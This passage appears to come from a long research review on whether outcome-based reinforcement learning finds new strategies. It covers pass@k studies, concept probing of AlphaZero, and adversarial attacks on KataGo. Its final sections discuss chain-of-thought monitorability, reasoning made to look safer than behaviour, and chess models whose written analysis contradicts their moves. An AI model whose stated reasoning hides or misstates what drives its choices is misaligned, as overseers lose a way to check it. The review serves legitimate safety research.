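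The trained model could combine skills it had practised separately. On some new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, it solved 60 to 70% of the problems, compared with almost none before training. This supports the idea that practising the parts of a solution can make a model likely to produce the whole. Sun and colleagues point out that programs are particularly easy to combine because the code for one effect can often be merged with the code for another. In their earlier work on mathematics, models combined skills much less successfully.

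On harder versions of familiar problems, the model's success rate was 50 to 75% one level above the training problems, 15 to 50% at the next level, and below 10% at the hardest. It stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly. Sun and colleagues think these problems require a new way of seeing the problem. Of the tests here, these problems are the closest to what people usually mean by a move 37. However, the model had never received a reward for solving them, so the result shows poor transfer but doesn't show whether direct training would have worked.

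### Adding a teacher

A curriculum can also include help from a stronger model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first test which problems a model solves within 256 attempts. They pick ten that it solves only after many attempts and ten that it doesn't solve, and fine-tune the model on the stronger model's worked solutions to them. Then they use ordinary GRPO on a larger set of problems near the limit of the model's ability. They repeat this cycle three times.

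They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

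These gains don't come from rewards alone, because the models also saw the teacher's solutions, which contained reasoning they had not found themselves. Cai and colleagues didn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed. Their study suggests that a few examples are enough to bridge a gap in a curriculum, which supports premise 2 less strongly than the Manufactoria result does.

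There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. For one model, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, while the problem-by-problem count gives 86. Another starting model, the one Wen and colleagues used to judge solutions, got none of the AIME 2024 problems right on its first attempt. A model that can judge such solutions would probably do better under other conditions, so test settings such as a limit on answer length may have held it back. Some of the gain could then come from adapting to those settings.

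Results for ordinary RLVR also vary widely around the average. Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points in pass@256 across the three tests without any teacher, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 15. Whether outcome training widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve evidently depends on the model and its training, so a single average cannot settle the dispute.

### Gains hidden by losses

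A fall in total pass@256 can hide new successes if the model loses more problems than it gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated gains from losses by following individual problems during training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others. The base model solved 711 of these at least once in 256 attempts and left 265 unsolved.

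After two passes through the training problems, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems it could not solve before. After 20 passes it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 it could solve before, a net loss of 114 problems. Much of the loss came late in training. On the two larger test sets, going from five passes to 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

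Many of the new successes could be luck. Suppose a model makes 256 attempts at a problem before training and 256 after, and training doesn't change its chance of success. If it succeeds only once, that success is equally likely to come before or after training. If it succeeds five times, the chance that all five come after training is only about 3%. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 17 had at least two correct answers and three had at least five. Only a handful of problems therefore provide firm evidence of discovery, and with 265 to choose from, even a few of those may be flukes. The losses are better established, since the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

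Yuan and colleagues blame the losses on what they call overtraining. If a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right during training, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise its pass@256. The training also keeps concentrating probability on the answers the model already prefers, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rare solutions to other problems can disappear.

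As a test, the researchers trained another version of the model only on problems where all eight of its current answers were wrong. Standard GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so it would have provided no training signal on these problems. The researchers instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which made the failed attempts less likely and other answers more likely. On two difficult benchmarks, this version's pass@256 rose above the base model's.

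The base model may already have been able to solve those problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 66% of groups of eight, yet its pass@256 is practically 100%. The experiment shows that learning from failure can help a model keep or find rare solutions, but not that the model learned to solve problems it had practically never solved.

Yuan and colleagues use this analysis to derive a practical method, which gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and ignores those where at least half its answers are correct. The table compares the method's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a simple form of ordinary outcome training.

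| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted toward unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On three of the four tests, the new method mainly avoids the losses. The ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30, from a single training run. These results are good evidence that some of the decline Yue and colleagues found was avoidable, but only weak evidence that the method adds abilities.

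### When a rare correct answer disappears

In the July workshop paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) tries to identify which problems a model loses the ability to solve. According to the paper's theory, this could happen if, for example, 1% of the model's answers to a problem are correct and most of the rest follow the same wrong approach. A group of eight answers would contain no correct one 92% of the time, so the problem would usually provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model use its most common approaches even more often. The correct answer may become too rare to find before training has reinforced it often enough.

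On this account, the losses should be concentrated on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10% of attempts. On easier problems the correct answer is usually common enough to be reinforced, and on much harder ones the base model has few correct answers to lose. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO lowered pass@256 on this middle group by about 39 points. Results on the hardest problems barely changed, so Zhou found no sign that training had discovered new solutions to them.

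Zhou then changed how the model trained on risky problems. If the base model got none of eight answers right, training ignored the reward for that problem and used a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Pass@256 on the middle group no longer fell. On the whole test, pass@1 was 29.0% and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. Like the weighting method, this mainly protects what the base model can already do. Zhou says it does not discover new kinds of solution.

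The paper's figures are hard to rely on. It reports about 654 lost problems in the middle group but only about 201 across all groups, so the two counts cannot describe the same set. Its first GRPO run also has the same pass@1 and pass@256 scores on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, to a tenth of a percentage point, as the 150-step run by Yue and colleagues, although Zhou reports training for 1,000 steps. Matching all four scores would be a remarkable coincidence for an independent experiment. The mechanism is plausible and fits the arithmetic of sampling, but somebody else needs to repeat the measurements.

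Kim, Lee and Yoon (October 2026) still treat sharpening as the normal effect of RLVR. In *Flat-RLVR*, they try to reduce it by looking for parameter settings at which small changes do little harm to the reward. At regular intervals, their method shifts the parameters slightly in the most harmful direction, computes an update that would improve the reward from there, and applies that update to the original parameters. They report higher pass@256 with three versions of outcome training and no loss of accuracy on single attempts. Their theory concerns the balance between common and rare correct answers, so it explains how a model might keep a rare strategy it already has, but not how it would find a new one.

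### What the tests leave out

Most of these models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and their training runs were short by current standards. The overtraining study used four GPUs in a single computer, compared with 224 for Olmo 3.1 Think, and limited answers during training to 3,072 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write on hard problems. More training could sharpen a model further, as in the Omni-MATH run, or give it time to make a jump like the one in Manufactoria. If Sun and colleagues had stopped their last stage after 400 steps, they would have seen almost no effect. Results from small models therefore don't settle what frontier training does.

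Testing very large k takes a lot of compute. To be 95% confident that a base model solves a problem less than once in a million attempts, a researcher would need about three million failures in a row. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 30 billion tokens for one problem. If the model fails at k = 1,024, the researcher can't tell whether a solution appears once in 5,000 attempts, which a long training run could easily find, or once in a trillion.

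The way researchers sample answers makes the problem worse. Yue and colleagues, the overtraining study and Zhou all used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. This temperature makes improbable tokens even rarer. If another token is almost certain, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 drops to about 1 in 4.6 million. Top-p then limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 95% of the total probability, which would exclude that token altogether. These settings help a model write coherently, but they also remove unlikely choices of the kind that made move 37 famous. A base model might therefore fail 256 times under test conditions and still find the solution during training, where Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

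Finally, pass@k counts the problems a model solves, regardless of the method used. A model could learn a new method for problems that its base model already solves another way, and its pass@256 would stay the same. The competition problems in these studies all have known solutions, so solving one more of them is not evidence of a strategy beyond human practice. A more direct test would sort both models' correct solutions by method and estimate how often the base model uses each one. Yue and colleagues came closest to this by measuring perplexity, but they covered only two problems, and perplexity measures how predictable the text is, which is a poor guide to whether the idea behind it is new.

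## Whether strategies learned from scratch can be put into human concepts

The experiments on language models provide little evidence about premise 3, that people can't follow some of the strategies outcome training finds. Game programs that learned without human examples allow a harder test, because nothing in their training steered them toward human ideas. If people can understand what even these programs learned, outcome training doesn't by itself make strategies unreadable.

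Much of this research concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applies AlphaGo Zero's combination of self-play and search to chess and other games.

### Reading concepts from a network

A neural network processes a chess position in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones called activations. Concept probing tests whether a simple formula can detect a human concept from these activations. Researchers might label thousands of positions by whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, and record one layer's activations for each. They then train a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the label, and test it on new positions. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the label from where the pieces are, whatever the network had learned.

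In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed every layer of the network for human chess concepts at many stages of training. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety, and the researchers defined another 116 themselves. Most probes did poorly on the untrained network and on the raw position, so their later success reflects something the network learned. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, many concepts quickly became readable. By 128,000 steps, the network's evaluations implied relative piece values close to those chess players use.

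One of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, and Kramnik thought this was because it valued the pieces more accurately. Later versions seemed to improve mainly at evaluating attacks on the king. An expert could therefore describe much of the program's progress in ordinary chess terms.

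AlphaZero's opening play still developed differently from that of people. Nearly all early recorded human games open with the same move, and players' choices widened over five centuries, while AlphaZero began by trying every first move and then narrowed its choices. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Many players consider this reply and the main alternative equally good.

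A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues therefore combined probes with tests of behavior to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One basic Hex concept is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them that both stones touch. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other, so the opponent cannot stop the stones from connecting. The researchers built boards on which the program could win only by correctly answering an attack on a bridge or a similar pattern. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win.

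The program began to pass these tests before the probes improved. Search found the right moves first, and the network learned the concepts later as it was trained to predict the search results. A probe of the network alone can therefore miss a concept that the whole program already uses.

The program learned the concept of a dead cell poorly. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Players learn not to waste moves there, but at the end of training the program still did so in a quarter of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program isn't penalized for a wasted move if the outcome stays the same. Rewarding a program for winning does little to teach it distinctions that don't affect who wins, even if people find them useful.

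### Where known concepts run out

The probes on AlphaZero also left much unexplained. Most stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to break each layer's activations into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of those in later layers. The match with Stockfish's formula for threats grew closer at first, then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger.

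A network can match a human formula poorly for reasons a chess player would easily understand. Stockfish also calculates a total score for each position, and McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate was furthest from it. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead, while Stockfish looks ahead only in its search.

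*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), is more pessimistic, concluding that AI systems become "increasingly alien" as they optimise for performance. The researchers probed a chess network with 270 million parameters for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, probes identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

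Their experiment doesn't test that claim. It compares the layers of one finished network, not weaker and stronger versions. This network also learned chess as a sequence-prediction problem instead of by self-play. Late layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that earlier layers used. McGrath and colleagues followed a network through training and found that many human concepts became easier to read from it as it improved, with exceptions such as threats.

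Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorized openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, with accuracy on knight outposts falling from 84% to 72%. They infer that the network relies on memorized patterns. That may be true, but the probes also had to transfer to unfamiliar positions, which could explain part of the drop. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better on average, but they had only 40 positions per concept to learn from.

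### Knowledge only the machine has

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already know how to label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and humans lacked. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best chess players.

They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, represented by a list of numbers $v$. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The method looks for

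$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

At every step, the inequalities require the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequalities are reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, keeps most of its entries at zero, so that the concept involves few activations. The zero vector also satisfies the inequalities, so a working version has to exclude it. Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because a concept that separates the two versions is likely to be complex.

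Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

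To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They derived a set of basic directions in the network's activations from each collection, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set could reconstruct it more accurately than the grandmasters' set, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

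Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
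| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They note that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that the players may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves. The study had no control group that studied other AlphaZero positions to test the second possibility. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply at least 0.3, so the evidence for learning is positive but weaker than it appears.

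One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, although the detour seems to achieve nothing. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would lose. A strong player can follow every part of this explanation, which combines familiar ideas in a new way.

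The concept behind the puzzle is much harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, which would fit much of good chess. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what their two example puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, without seeing any description. Experts can apparently learn to use some machine concepts from examples before anyone can fully put those concepts into words.

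The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters selected for teachable concepts. A rejected vector doesn't necessarily represent something people could never learn, since many were familiar or too specific to be useful. The method also looks for one concept behind each plan. It might not explain a plan that depends on dozens of small considerations, and a human reader might not understand such a plan either. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an early version of the study, names the focus on single concepts as a limitation.

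### How people take up machine strategies

After AlphaGo, professional Go players had strong reasons to learn from machines, and all their games were recorded. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

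Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. Before these programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

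The players evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, and did not just memorize the programs' moves, which wouldn't require any understanding. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too, and so did replies to opponents who had just departed from it. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had become unique by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports a causal link between the programs and the improvement. Korean players without access to such a program during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

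Human openings in Go changed less after AlphaGo than the fame of move 37 might suggest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed more than 118,000 human games from 1600 to 2024. The distribution of the first two moves shifted sharply in 2018, but its rate of change soon returned to the level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, unlike in the 1930s, when young professionals overturned much of the accepted theory. Human and machine play may already have been converging. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* found that human moves have increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero over the last 300 years, with a steep rise since 2017. Much of what outcome training found in Go was apparently close enough to human theory for players to build on.

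In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested with 1,155 people whether a machine's strategy can persist after contact with the machine ends. Participants chose ten moves through a network of nodes, and each move gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a program trained by trial and error on 1,000 networks found the strategy in less than five minutes.

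Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machine players in the first generation. Later players used scores to choose someone from the previous generation to learn from, and then solved networks for the next generation to study. Among the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy. Of the 15 populations that started with machine players, nine kept the strategy in every generation, and the other six learned it but then lost it. In each later generation of these 15 populations, between 30% and 50% of the people also stated the strategy in their own words.

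The experiment shows that people can adopt a strategy they would rarely have found themselves. But the strategy fits in one sentence, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can follow a complicated one. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine strategy lasts among humans only if it is hard for people to discover, easy enough to learn and visibly better. They contrast Go with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose success has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

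### A shorter program for sorting

Low-level strategies can be readable too. AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that Mankowitz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, used a method based on AlphaZero to write short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. Its reward depended on whether a program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. For sorting three numbers, it found a 17-instruction program, one instruction shorter than the best human version the researchers compared it with.

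Suppose a program has to sort three numbers, A, B and C, and has already made sure that B is no larger than C. The human version then calculates the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's version calculates only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer because C can't be smaller than B. For the numbers 5, 2 and 7, both versions give 2.

The new shortcut improved a routine that programmers had already optimised heavily, and engineers added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library. Anyone who can program can check the shortcut in a minute, but the whole program is short enough to read line by line. A program with thousands of such shortcuts would be too long for that.

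### Superhuman play without an expected concept

A program can consistently beat the best players without mastering all the concepts they rely on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an example in KataGo. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it practised against progressively stronger versions of the program.

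The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to capture a large group of stones that formed a closed loop. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

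The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it. A competent amateur would normally notice that a large group was about to be captured. KataGo usually protects its groups very well, but whatever it uses to evaluate their safety fails on some groups that form loops. A researcher could probably train an accurate probe for group safety on ordinary games, where KataGo's evaluation and the human concept would nearly always agree. High accuracy on those games would not reveal the positions where the two differ.

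The flaw also persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. It fits Demski's warning that a network's concepts may match human ones only in ordinary cases.

The adversary's strategy was still legible to humans. Reward for winning had led the adversary to a plan that good players would hardly have considered, but human experts learned it and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

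## Whether written reasoning stays readable under outcome training

AlphaZero and KataGo gave researchers only moves and activations to study. Language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so an obvious way to test premise 3 is to check whether that text gets harder to follow as outcome training continues. The results are easy to misread, because written reasoning can let a reader down in several unrelated ways. Suppose a language model has to choose a chess move:

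- It may use odd notation, such as fragments, mixed languages or private abbreviations. Someone who learned the notation could follow the analysis.
- Its reasoning may be unfaithful. The model writes a clear argument for the move, but that argument isn't what led to the choice.
- It may leave the reasoning unwritten, working out the move in its activations and writing only "knight to f5". The missing analysis could be quite ordinary.
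- Its strategy may have no human description. Even a complete and honest record of how the model chose the move would contain no plan that a strong player could follow and use, as with the longest tablebase wins.

Premise 3 is only that outcome training leads to strategies with no human description. The other problems still matter for safety because they remove one way to check what a model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes similar distinctions. It measures whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer, but leaves faithfulness to separate tests.

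### What reward does to the text

Under a pure outcome reward, a clear solution and a garbled one score the same if they end in the same answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this is an advantage, because a model trained only on results has no direct incentive to conceal bad aims in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable. But Pachocki's argument also implies that a model has no direct incentive to write clearly.

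Any clarity a model's written reasoning has at the start of outcome training comes from pretraining, which probably makes ordinary sentences the form of reasoning the model can use best. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this could change as developers scale up reinforcement learning and human text accounts for less of what a model has learned.

Written reasoning could change by accident. In any one batch, a useless phrase may appear in more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse, so the updates to its probability cancel out only on average. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls that probability back. Suppose each update moves the phrase's log-odds by 0.01, up or down at random. After 10,000 updates the typical shift is 0.01 × √10,000, or 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. After 90,000 updates the factor is about 20. Among thousands of useless phrases,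 a few would drift much further. This could explain o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy", which the commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* also compares to language drift.

Length penalties have a more consistent effect. Some words in an explanation help only the reader, and a length penalty lowers the model's reward for including them. A model trained this way could drop much of its grammar and explanation before its answers got any worse.

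Developers can also reward reasoning for how it looks. This can keep the text readable, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that it may make the text a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. The paper adds that supervising the reasoning might also make models reason in safer ways. A model usually uses the same parameters to produce its reasoning and its final answer, so training the answers to please a reader can affect the reasoning too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning look safer than the behavior is.

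### DeepSeek's models

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and for format but no examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose steeply, but its chains of thought were often hard to read and switched between languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company began with fine-tuning on readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy.

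Switching between languages is an odd way to write, but a reader who knows both can follow it. The small loss of accuracy might mean that mixing languages helped the model a little, or it might be the usual effect of giving a model a second thing to optimise.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) seemed to find a more serious problem in R1 itself. Jose sampled three answers from R1 to each of 100 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and had GPT-4o rate how illegible the reasoning was. About a fifth of the answers scored 7 or more, and many of these contained long stretches of gibberish.

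In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code. The main difference was that another company hosted R1, an open model available from several companies.

| | Jose's run (hosted by Targon) | Repeat (hosted by Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
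| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the repeat, only three answers scored as high as 5, and nostalgebraist found none of the reasoning illegible in any meaningful sense. Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference. But the version that wrote clearly also gave better answers, which suggests that something was wrong with the other one. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how one company ran the model, not from something R1 had learned from its rewards.

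For the move 37 argument, it also matters whether the illegible text helped. Of the 60 most illegible answers in Jose's run, 42 were wrong. On the questions where the reasoning had been least legible on average, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. The gibberish was evidently no better than the clear reasoning R1 could have written, though Jose points out that it might still have been better than no reasoning. In a separate test with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although clearer reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse ones on others. So there is no good evidence here of a private language that works better than a human one. Jose thinks the paper's results for Qwen models may be less sensitive to the host, but isn't confident.

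### Better chess moves, worse chess analysis

Readable text can be wrong about what the model is doing, and a chess experiment shows how outcome training can cause this. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models to find the best move in chess puzzles. They chose chess because a program can check both the move and most of what a player might say about it.

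They first fine-tuned both models on 10,000 analyses in a fixed layout, which they had generated from the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations. Each analysis covers three candidate moves and lists, for each one, any capture, check or mate, a likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning. It ends by naming the best move. This stage taught the models to present their claims in a format that a simple program could parse.

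One copy of each model then trained with GRPO on 50,000 puzzles, with a reward for the move it chose and none for the analysis. The reward was a separate network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance of winning after the move. Another copy also received rewards for its claims, a method the researchers call verifiable process supervision. Its total reward was

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

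where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the move, and each $r_k$ between 0 and 1 scores one type of claim. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the claims count in total. A stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is close to Stockfish's figure, and less as the error grows.

The weights $w_k$ change during training to focus it on the types of claim the model scores worst on. If $\mu_k$ is the recent average score for a type of claim, its weight is proportional to $\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)$, with a minimum so that no type drops out. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on winning chances, and $T$ is 0.25. Winning chances would then get about 88% of the weight. Without this adjustment, once a model had mastered the easy claims, training would put less pressure on it to improve on the hard ones.

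Kim and colleagues tested the models on new positions with an average of 27 legal moves each.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in stated winning chance | Final move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then process rewards too | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
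| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then process rewards too | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

After outcome training, the models found the best move more than twice as often, but the error in their stated winning chances rose by 46% for one model and 112% for the other. The last column shows how often a model's final move was the candidate it had given the highest chance of winning. After training, 69% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's final moves contradicted its own analysis. Qwen3-8B also compared fewer moves, an average of 1.65 different candidates instead of 2.2, and often listed the same move more than once.

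A model that always wrote 50% could never be wrong by more than 50 points. With an average error of 73 points, the stated chances must often have been high when the true chances were low, or the reverse, unless the scoring counted missing figures as large errors. In either case, the models can't have used these figures to pick good moves. They were choosing better moves by some computation they did not write down, while the text around the moves came to have little to do with the choice.

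With process rewards, both models chose moves just as well and wrote much more accurate analysis. The false analysis therefore gave them no advantage, and remained only because nothing rewarded accuracy. This counts against a strong reading of premise 3, that models must give up readable reasoning to perform better.

The process rewards only partly solve the problem. A player can choose a move by instinct and then write a correct commentary on it, and a model could learn to do the same. Even when the analysis is consistent with the move, it may not have produced the move. The method also works only where somebody knows which claims to check and has a program that can check them. Stockfish can do this for chess, but nobody has an equivalent for a research plan or a business negotiation.

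Kim and colleagues also trained models on outcomes without the 10,000 examples, so that the models reasoned in their own way. They compared these with process-supervised versions of nearly equal accuracy, and had three language models rate the text from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For the two models, the overall averages were 2.6 and 2.3 with outcome training alone, and 3.4 and 3.3 with process supervision. Part of this gap must come from the well-organised examples, which only the process-supervised models had seen.

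In a further experiment with Qwen3-4B, the length limit strongly affected the reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often wrote long passages that went through the legal moves without analysing them. With a limit of 1,024, it settled on passages of about 200 tokens and did about as well as with 2,048. With a limit of 512, it never learned the task. Under the longest limit, answers of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, while answers of more than 1,024 tokens were right only 27% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the long passages reflect confusion, although harder positions may also have led to longer answers.

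Kim and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in mathematics when they trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Compared with fine-tuning on examples alone, adding an outcome reward raised correct answers from 44.6% to 76.0% but lowered the share of answers that matched the model's own written conclusion from 82.1% to 62.1%. The paper's figures show that the arithmetic in the steps improved slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8% correct, although its summary says outcome training made it worse. Process rewards raised arithmetic accuracy to 90.5% and consistency to 88.9%, with 76.3% of answers correct.

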